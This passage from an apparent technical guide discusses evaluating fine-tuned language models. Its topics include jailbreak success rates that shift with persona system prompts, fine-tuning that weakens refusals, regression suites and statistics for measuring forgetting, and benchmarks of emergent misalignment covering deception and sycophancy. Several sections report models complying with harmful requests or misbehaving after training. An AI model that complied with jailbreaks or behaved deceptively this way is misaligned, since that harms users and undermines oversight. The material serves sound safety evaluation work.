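Jailbreak tests usually run the model without a system prompt, although deployed models nearly always have one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. It tested seven open models against three attacks, both with no system prompt and with five system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of these system prompts mentioned safety.

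One attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B with no system prompt and on 58% with the conscientious personality. One of the personalities reduced the success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. On Llama 2 13B, ordinary role prompts that users had shared online changed the attack success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. The prompt for a philosophy tutor caused the largest increase.

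For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher attack success rate than no system prompt. This count is weak evidence of an effect, because if the six conditions differed only at random, at least one personality would beat the empty prompt about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of 21 cases. The size of the changes is better evidence. With 50 requests, a rise from 2% to 58% is a rise from 1 success to 29, which is far too large to be chance.

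Park and colleagues propose a stability score, equal to one minus twice the standard deviation of the attack success rate (ASR) across system prompts. Under one attack, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same ASR with no system prompt (88% and 90%), but their stability scores were 0.881 and 0.621. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Vicuna 7B scored 0.977 because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time under every prompt. The lowest and highest ASR are easier to interpret than the stability score, and the prompts tested should include those the developer expects to deploy.

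### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can remove a behaviour that no prompt could shift. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They compared the trait-trained model with a baseline from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in baseline | Fall in trait-trained model |
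|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training gave little protection against what the fine-tuning directly taught. It reduced the average fall in score by only about 0.07 on the two health evaluations, compared with 0.26 on the three unrelated to health. It therefore seems mainly to have stopped fine-tuning on bad medical advice from causing bad behaviour in other areas.

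This is weaker evidence than the persona experiment, because the baseline had received no reinforcement learning. A long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model just as durable. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result preliminary. Fine-tuning the comparison model from the persona experiment on the same bad advice would help separate the two explanations.

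Most later fine-tuning isn't hostile, but it can still weaken the behaviour by accident. A company might, for example, train the hedging model on its customer-support conversations, in which staff rarely express doubt. In the animal-welfare experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples removed the advantage of document training, which suggests that this risk is realistic. To measure it, the developer fine-tunes π and π0 on the same data and tests both at intervals. The gap between their hedging rates shows how much of the training effect remains, as in the long-conversation tests.

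Resistance to fine-tuning isn't always desirable. A company that licenses a model may have a good reason to remove its hedging, and should be able to do so with a modest amount of data. But when a model's parameters are public and anyone can fine-tune it, the developer wants a safety rule to be as hard as possible to remove. In both cases it is useful to report how many examples it takes to halve the training effect, along with the kind of data and the learning rate, since a higher learning rate can erase a behaviour with fewer examples.

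## Building a set of tests for lost capability and safety

A model that hedges in the right places, even under pressure, may still write worse code than it did before it was adapted. Developers look for such losses by running a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, on both the reference model π0 and the adapted model π, and most of the work is in choosing the tests.

### Choosing and running the tests

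A sensible place to start is a list of what people use the model for, drawn from usage logs, support requests and the product's own documentation. The developer picks a test for each item and notes how the training might damage it. For the assistant that learned to hedge, part of the list might look like this:

| What users rely on | Test | How training to hedge might damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Short factual questions | The model expresses doubt and never gives the answer |
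| Working code | Programming problems with unit tests | The model adds caveats inside the code |
| Output that other software can read | Questions that require an answer in JSON, a structured data format | A caveat before the opening bracket makes the output unreadable |
| Obeying limits on length and layout | IFEval | Hedges push the answer over the word limit |
| Answers in other languages | Maths problems in ten languages | The training data were all in English |
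| Refusing dangerous requests | Harmful requests | The model complies and adds a warning |

The developer should test both models with the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and scoring program. This means running π0 again instead of copying its published scores, which usually come from a different set-up. Identical settings can still penalise one model more than the other. If π's hedged answers run past a 256-token limit, it loses marks because they are cut off. A scoring program that accepts only a single letter will also reject "Probably B, though the sources disagree". The developer should count cut-off and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, because they have different causes and fixes.

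A benchmark is saturated when strong models get almost everything right, which makes it too easy to reveal a modest loss. For example, a model that can no longer solve competition problems may still score 97% on school arithmetic. A benchmark on which π0 scores only slightly above chance is also a poor choice, because the score has little room to fall. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25% on average, so a model that drops from 35% to 30% has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Questions that π0 gets right often, but not always, are the most sensitive to a loss.

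Contamination means that the model's earlier training text included the test questions. π inherits this from π0, but comparing the two models doesn't entirely remove its effect. If π0 answers from memory, training could damage π's reasoning without changing its score. Training could also disturb the memorised answers and lower the score while leaving the reasoning intact. Rewording the questions or changing their numbers helps to separate these cases. If the score falls on the original questions but not on the new versions, this suggests that the model has mainly lost memorised answers.

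Overlap between the test and the new training data is worse, because it raises only π's score. As with other held-out tests, the developer should remove near-duplicates, which can appear because a model that writes synthetic training data may reproduce well-known benchmark questions from its own training data. This still leaves data that share a test's subject and style, which can preserve the tested skill while others decline. A benchmark can also influence the choice of training data. Kim and colleagues select preference data partly by how little its vocabulary resembles that of general-capability datasets. A developer who used datasets from the regression suite for this comparison would be tuning the training data to the tests.

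### How CapTrack divides up a model's abilities

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, define forgetting broadly, as any systematic change from the original model that harms its capabilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it carries out instructions. They compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting and found that most had tested knowledge, while none had tested tool use, answer style or whether a model keeps its commitments over several turns. Their own suite has three groups of tests:

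- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well. It includes knowledge, reasoning, understanding a supplied text, keeping to the evidence, and coping with rephrased questions, unfamiliar subjects and other languages.
- WILL covers what a model does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and the length and formatting of its answers.
- HOW covers execution, such as following instructions, producing valid structured output, calling tools, remembering earlier turns, handling long documents and citing sources.

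The suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and has about 19,300 samples. One benchmark can serve several purposes. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, tests skill when used in its original form, robustness when reworded, and execution when the answer has to fit a JSON template. A model that solves the problem but breaks the template loses marks under HOW but not CAN. All models run on the same software at temperature 0. Of the 52 metrics, 14 depend on an AI judge, and the measured changes had an average standard deviation of only about 1.1 percentage points across judges.

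CapTrack reports each score s as a percentage change from the original model:

$$\Delta_k = 100\times\frac{s_k(\pi)-s_k(\pi_0)}{s_k(\pi_0)}$$

Thede and colleagues call a relative fall in score of 5–10% moderate, 10–20% major and more than 20% catastrophic. A drop from 80 to 76 points is therefore a 5% loss, while a drop from 20 to 16 is a 20% loss. As they acknowledge, this makes a model with high starting scores look more stable than one with low starting scores that lost the same number of points.

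Relative changes can be especially misleading for safety. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests before training and 90% afterwards, its refusal score has fallen by 5.3%, which barely counts as moderate, but the number of dangerous requests it carries out has doubled. Safety results are easier to interpret when reported as failure rates before and after training.

### What CapTrack found

Thede and colleagues trained seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, half of them from the specialist field, and 126,000 for DPO, 40% of them specialist. The average change was −12.66% after supervised fine-tuning and −2.43% after DPO.

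To test whether differences in data and learning rate explained the gap between the two methods, the researchers ran a control experiment that matched the number of examples, the mix of subjects, the learning rate and the batch size. The change after DPO was still only −2.71%. The smaller loss after DPO doesn't seem to be due to the models learning less, either. On LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, scores across the seven models rose by an average of 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after fine-tuning. But on a test of causal claims in biomedical text, all seven scored higher after fine-tuning than after DPO.

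CapTrack counts shorter answers and plainer formatting as losses, so the −12.66% doesn't mean that the models became an eighth less capable. The table shows some of the changes after fine-tuning on legal data.

| Category | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the main points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
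| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

A law firm might welcome shorter answers but would probably object if they left out points. Thede and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that whether a change in default behaviour is harmful depends on the application.

Some of the largest losses in ability were in languages other than English. The Llama models' multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4% after fine-tuning, and even DPO reduced multilingual scores by about 9% in some cases. A developer who runs only popular benchmarks could easily miss such losses. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 0.7% on IFEval, but lost 16.4% in multilingual robustness.

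Larger models did not consistently lose less. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data did not reliably help either, which suggests that a developer teaching a habit like hedging won't prevent forgetting by avoiding specialist data. Merging the trained model with the original, or restricting training to low-rank updates (LoRA), reduced the losses only by giving up some of what the model had learned.

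Running DPO after fine-tuning recovered much of what some models had lost. In the Llama models, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Coverage of the main points went from a loss of 14.1% to a gain of 4.8%, although Thede and colleagues caution that padding could produce such a recovery. They also trained three models by reinforcement learning, using a learned reward for legal work. The average loss was about 4%, closer to the loss from DPO than to that from fine-tuning, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. This evidence is early, since it covers only three models and one subject.

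A developer would need to adjust CapTrack before using it on the hedging model. One of its style metrics measures how often a model hedges, which the training is meant to change. Another test cuts the question off the end of a long prompt and has a judge decide whether the model attempted the task or refused. After fine-tuning, the Gemma models' score fell by 54.9% because they refused more often. But pointing out that the question is missing is a good response, and a judge might count it as a refusal, so the answers are worth reading before treating a lower score as a loss.

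### Testing for lost safety

CapTrack includes harmful requests and tests of truthfulness, but none of its 28 benchmarks is dedicated to sycophancy, privacy or social bias. A safety suite should cover those three as well as harmful compliance, over-refusal and honesty.

Harmful compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model carries out, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. XSTest measures both with a version of the matched prompts described earlier. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

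Many developers test honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that language models often answer fluently but falsely. The same kind of training can raise one model's TruthfulQA score and lower another's. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. Gemma-2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on TruthfulQA after healthcare and financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal and financial training.

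To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often a correct answer changes. This test is particularly important for the hedging model, which might learn to express doubt about its answers whenever a user disagrees. For a simple privacy test, the developer can put a customer's phone number in a document that the system prompt marks as confidential, then have a user ask for the number.

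Bias tests change only one detail, such as a patient's sex or ethnicity, and check whether the model's advice changes. Specialist training can widen these differences. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on medical text did worse than the original on every safety measure, including demographic bias.

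### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Training can make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests even when the training data contain nothing dangerous. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B gave more harmful answers after training on ordinary instruction data, and Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect after training Llama 2 7B on school maths problems.

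Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two common instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, without any safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds. Both models carried out more harmful requests after training on either set.

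Fraser and colleagues then replaced the human-written Dolly answers and the existing Alpaca answers with answers the Llama model wrote itself. Training on these did much less damage, and one epoch on the Dolly questions made the model slightly safer. This suggests the damage came mostly from unfamiliar content or style in the answers. If the same holds for larger models, training a model on its own answers with hedges added, as Eikema and colleagues did, should weaken refusals less than training it on another model's writing.

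More recent experiments have found the same problem in newer and larger models. In *SafeGene* (2026), the average attack success rate across five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after training on ordinary tasks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial increase in harmful answers from models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters after one pass through Dolly, but the learning rate was 25 times the one Fraser and colleagues used, which may have made the effect larger. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, medical versions of two Qwen3 models had lower safety scores than the originals, and the gap was wider for the model with 32 billion parameters (1.55 points) than for the one with 8 billion (1.10 points).

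Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training, with some medical models safer than their general counterparts and others less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the version that did best on each task. After training on school maths, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's share rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on yes-or-no reading questions.

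The choice of test can reverse the result. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths, it became safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, even though the same judge graded both.

Some apparent safety losses are scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, models started replying to harmful requests with single letters, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers rose to 48.7% after this training. To catch incoherent answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Paramkusham found a simpler error in a scoring program that looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 1B often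 used a curly one, so the program missed those refusals and inflated the model's attack success rate several times over.

In Paramkusham's corrected results, the average attack success rate of the two safety-aligned models rose by only 3.3 percentage points, though Gemma's rate rose by 10.3 points after healthcare training. Mixing in answers from a safety dataset, which should have protected the models, raised the rate by 9.6 points on average. So a developer should run the safety tests even if the training data contain safety examples.

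Nearly all these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They give good reason to expect that harmless training can weaken refusals, but we can't use them to predict how much a large model would lose from reinforcement learning against a written principle.

### Combining the results

A suite produces dozens of numbers, and developers often reduce them to an average. Kim and colleagues, for example, define forgetting as the fall in a model's mean score across all benchmarks. Two alternatives are to report the worst category, or to set a limit on the loss in each category and reject any model that exceeds one. Suppose a developer has trained three versions of the hedging model, with the following changes in percentage points:

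| Category | Largest loss allowed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Code | 3 | +2 | −2 | −3 |
| Other languages | 5 | −14 | −2 | −5 |
| Following instructions | 3 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| **Worst category** | | −14 | −4 | −5 |

Only model C stays within every limit. Model A has the best mean because its small gains offset a severe loss in other languages. Model B ranks first when models are judged by their worst category, because a four-point loss in refusals then counts as less serious than a five-point loss in other languages.

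The mean also depends on how many tests each category has. CapTrack has six benchmarks for knowledge and skills but only two for long documents, so a plain average over benchmarks would give knowledge and skills three times the weight of long documents. Thede and colleagues found that models with almost no average change often had substantial losses in particular groups. Averaging within each category and then across categories corrects the weighting, but a gain in one category can still hide a loss in another.

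Reporting the worst category's result doesn't obscure a severe loss in the same way, but it is sensitive to noise. If a suite has 20 categories, training has changed none of them, and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the worst category will still appear to fall by nearly four points on average. This apparent fall grows as categories are added, so the developer needs a statistical test before acting on a drop in the worst category.

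Separate limits for each category are usually the best basis for a decision, because they let the developer be strict about refusals and more relaxed about trivia. The developer should set them before seeing the results, to avoid relaxing whichever limit the preferred model exceeds. The developer has to judge what users can tolerate when choosing the limits. The mean is still useful for comparing models that meet every limit.

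A limit works only if the categories are narrow enough. SORRY-Bench, the set of harmful requests that Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 requests in 44 categories of ten. A model that used to refuse everything and now answers all ten requests in one category would lose only 2.3 points overall. But ten requests are too few to enforce a one-point limit, since one changed answer moves the category's score by ten points. The developer will need to write more requests for the kinds of harm that matter most.

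## Telling real losses from noise and from changed habits

Suppose the hedging model's score on a 1,000-question test falls from 80% to 78%. Before acting on this, the developer needs to know whether the score would also fall on other questions, and whether the model has lost the ability to answer or only changed how it answers.

Both models answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose π got 70 questions wrong that π0 had got right, and 50 right that π0 had got wrong. The other 880 questions don't help to decide which model is better, because both models scored the same on them. If training had no effect on accuracy, each of the 120 flips would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With b answers lost and c gained, the statistic is

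$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(70-50)^2}{120}=3.33$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If training had made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

The p-value depends on the version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction that subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c, which would raise the p-value here to 0.08. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided test, since a developer checking for damage only cares about falls. That test gives about 0.04. The developer should choose the version before seeing the results, because the choice here determines whether the fall counts as significant.

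Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Kübler and colleagues show that the standard error of the difference is roughly √(flip rate / number of questions), or 1.1 points here. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.8 points. With paired results, they could attribute a fall of 0.79% in a compressed Llama 3.1 8B model to real damage, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

The net fall of two points doesn't show the 70 lost answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that each loss matters, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions lost 3.56% of answers on four unrelated tasks and gained 3.61%, so its average accuracy rose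 by 0.05 points.

However, random variation would also produce equal losses and gains. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its result will differ between two runs half the time. Results can change even at temperature 0, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time. The simplest check is to run π0 twice. If its second run loses 45 answers and gains 45, most of the 70 losses are probably noise. Retesting the 70 lost questions requires running both models, because π0 may have answered some of them correctly by chance.

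A separate experiment by Cho and colleagues gives better evidence of losses that average accuracy hides. They trained a smaller Qwen model on another task at several learning rates and measured retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. At the lowest rate, retention on unrelated tasks was 97.0% and average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. At a rate 30 times higher, retention was 82.2%, but average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in retention.

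### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses cause more flips on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues call the share of questions that go from right to wrong forgetting, F, and the share that go from wrong to right backward transfer, BT. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. It then makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so at accuracy a, lucky guesses account for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% guessed 6.7% of the questions correctly and knew the answers to 73.3%, so it could forget at most 73.3%.

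The gap is larger for weaker models. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a model that scores about 49% on MMLU and finds that it could lose at most 32.3%.

To estimate how much forgetting is due to chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it:

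$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

In the running example, F_chance is 1.5%, so forgetting falls from 7.0% to 5.5%. The correction for backward transfer is the same size, which reduces gains from 5.0% to 3.5% and leaves the net fall at two points. (Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a fall from 80% to 70% and give the adjusted forgetting as about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

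The correction may be much too small. It uses the error rate on all questions, but a model gets answers right by chance only on questions it can't reliably answer, where a new random choice among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If π and π0 reliably answered the same 73.3% of questions and chose independently at random on the rest, about 50 answers in 1,000 would go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. But if π repeated π0's random choices, which is plausible because it started as the same model, chance would cause no flips. Running π0 twice gives a better estimate of the noise than the formula does, though it can't show how often π would repeat π0's choices.

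Harmon and colleagues applied their measures to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. The table summarises what they found.

| Training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Similar to instruction tuning | More, especially in maths and logic |
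| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, with little data | Low | Few |
| The same, with a lot of data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models usually forgot less. Averaging a model's parameters with those of an earlier version did not reliably reduce forgetting.

The hedging model is most like the case of an instruction-tuned model trained on little data. That similarity is reassuring, although the training in that case taught reasoning rather than a habit. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.6, so the counts probably include some sampling noise that the guessing correction doesn't remove.

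### How many questions a test needs

If 10% of answers flip on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/1,000), or about 1 point. Using 16 times as many questions only cuts it by a factor of four, to 0.25 points.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real change that a test would detect 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.8 points with 1,000 questions and 0.7 points with 16,000. With 1,000 questions, a real fall of one point would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,800 questions.

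Small changes are easier to detect when fewer answers flip. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, treats a 3.0-point gain between two systems that rarely disagreed as better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between two that disagreed often. The smallest detectable effect also varies between benchmarks in the same suite, from 0.008 to 0.087 in *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests. A result of "no significant change" can therefore hide a much larger loss on one test than on another.

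Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since they cost money without helping to detect a difference. They cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the questions that flipped. But they studied compressed models, and training towards a new behaviour could change answers that π0 gave confidently. A developer should therefore first check on a full test that the questions it plans to drop are stable.

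Sampling several answers to each question also helps, but as with adoption rates, it can't make up for having few questions. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Treating repeated runs as independent can overstate the evidence. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 programming tasks 13 times, for 468 runs per condition. Because runs of the same task gave similar results, the 468 runs provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent runs, depending on the model and the measure. One apparent effect of 27.6 points was below the minimum detectable effect of 34.9 points, so the study reports it as an estimate rather than a finding.

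These calculations all apply to a single trained model. Training again with a different random seed might give a different result, so a claim about the training method needs several runs. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training at one learning rate improved performance on the new task by an average of 3.3 points across two seeds, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

### False alarms across many tests

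If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and training has caused no losses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests in the same suite are rarely independent, so the exact figure will differ, but a single significant drop among 20 tests is still weak evidence of a real loss.

The strictest remedy is to limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.25% for 20 tests. Holm's version relaxes the cutoff slightly after each significant result. Both make real losses harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, correcting for 666 comparisons raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

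False-discovery correction instead limits the expected share of reported losses that are false. In the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, the developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable false-discovery rate q. They then find the largest rank i for which

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and report every result up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, the fifth is 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With q = 5%, the first four cutoffs are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the developer reports four losses. Holm's method would report only one.

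False-discovery correction suits a regression suite better, because the developer can catch false alarms by retesting the reported losses on new questions, while a missed loss reaches users. It also makes sense to choose a few critical tests in advance, such as refusing dangerous requests, and keep them out of the correction. Otherwise, adding more trivia tests would make a loss of safety harder to detect.

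### Testing against a tolerance

A model may have lost capability even if the measured loss isn't statistically significant. In the running example, the 95% interval for the loss is about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a four-point loss.

To show that a loss is acceptably small, the developer runs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance set for that category. Suppose the tolerance is three points. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the loss is 3.8 points, so the model fails the test, even though the loss was not significant under McNemar's test. With 16,000 questions and the same rates of loss and gain, the loss would be highly significant, but its upper limit would be about 2.4 points, which is within the tolerance.

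Some studies choose their tolerance less carefully. Kübler and colleagues criticise one study for calling accuracy changes of 0–2% negligible without considering estimation error. Colasurdo and colleagues count a capability as retained when its score is within evaluation noise of the original model's. This rule has a similar weakness, because a smaller test is noisier and so makes it easier to conclude that nothing was lost.

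A model may show no losses merely because it barely changed. To guard against this, Colasurdo and colleagues chose training material that the model initially handled poorly and reported how much its parameters changed. Training on Welsh text reduced the model's perplexity on unseen Welsh text by 76%, meaning it predicted the text much better, and its scores on four unrelated benchmarks did not fall. A study of the hedging model can guard against the same problem by reporting the adoption rate next to any claim that nothing was lost.

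In their next experiment, they trained the Welsh model to generate images in an anime style. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.2%, but its perplexity on ordinary English text rose to 17 times that of the original model. A developer who ran only MMLU would have missed this rise, however many questions they used.

### Lost ability or changed habit

Even when a score has really fallen, the model may still have the ability. It may refuse, give an answer too short to include what the test requires, or put the answer in a place the scoring program doesn't check. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy measured at one moment can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. To tell which has happened, the developer has to change the conditions and see whether the answers come back.

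Re-scoring the saved responses is the easiest check. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, while others replied with a number from the answer options when the scoring program required a letter. Reading a few dozen of the lost answers will usually reveal problems like these.

A clearer prompt is the next thing to try. For the hedging model, it could be "Give your best answer first, then any doubts." Adding worked examples to the prompt can help further by showing the expected format. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had been given extra pretraining on code or maths. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with an ordinary chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Worked examples are less suitable for tests of safety or truthfulness, because they may teach the model the behaviour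 the test is meant to measure.

The developer should give both models the new prompt and rerun the whole test, since the prompt might help π0 just as much. Retrying only the 70 lost questions would also exaggerate the recovery, because on a four-option test a model that guessed would get 17 or 18 of them right.

If prompting doesn't work, the developer can briefly retrain a copy of the model on the old task. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then on another. Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but returned to nearly 100% when the researchers retrained the model on half of the old task's data. Even at the end of training on the new task, they could recover 96%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests, as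 a rough rule, that hidden knowledge often returns after training on 50 to 100 examples, while lost knowledge requires extensive retraining.

Recovery is convincing evidence that a model kept its knowledge if the retraining examples don't contain the facts being tested. A hundred questions about other films can't teach a model who directed *Two of Us*, so if it can answer after retraining on them, it must have kept that fact. The evidence is weaker for skills, because the examples might teach the skill again. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill and see how much it learns.

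Users can be worse off even if the model's lost abilities can be fully recovered, because they use the model as released, with their own prompts. An answer it gives only after retraining is no use to them. A model that refuses dangerous requests only when reminded has become less safe, even if it can still recognise them. Failure to recover an answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a better prompt might have worked.

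These checks mainly help the developer choose a fix. If re-scoring recovers most of the answers, the problem is in the test. If a clearer prompt recovers them, the developer can change the system prompt or add better-formatted examples to the training data. If neither works, mixing old tasks into the training may help. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, mixing in questions and answers that the original model had generated turned an average loss of 4.3 points on unrelated tasks into a gain of 1.1, with almost no effect on learning the new task.

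### When lost ability looks like changed behaviour

The opposite mistake is to treat a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. A model that has forgotten some facts will give more false answers, and a judge may conclude that it has become dishonest. Lost ability can also be mistaken for good behaviour, as in the tool-use tests described earlier.

This problem affects research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training. For four of them (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), a judge compares the response with a reference answer, so lost knowledge can raise the misbehaviour score.

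EMERGE therefore also measures the average change on three capability tests, which cover science questions, school maths and following instructions. It defines misalignment as the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If misalignment rises while capability falls by more than 5 percentage points, it flags the result as potentially confounded. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets each. Averaged over the datasets, capability fell by more than 5 points in two of the models.

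| Model | Change in capability (points) | Increase in misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | −6.7 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5.9 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.3 | 0.220 |

Ministral had the largest increase in misalignment of the eight models, and lost capability may account for some of it. But capability loss can't be the whole explanation, because the two Gemma models became misaligned to about the same degree even though only the smaller one lost capability.

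For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. On the four behaviours judged against a reference, misalignment rose by 0.261 on average after training on bad answers and fell by 0.023 in the controls. The models trained on bad answers lost 1.5 points more capability than the controls, which seems too little to explain the difference in misalignment. Across all the trained models, the correlation between capability change and misalignment was weak, at most 0.27 in absolute value. These results are good evidence that most of the average effect is a real change in behaviour, but they don't show how much of Ministral's score comes from such a change.

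Because the flag uses an average, a 12-point fall in maths alone would stay under the limit. A developer using this approach should look at the three tests separately and choose capability tests that resemble the behavioural ones.

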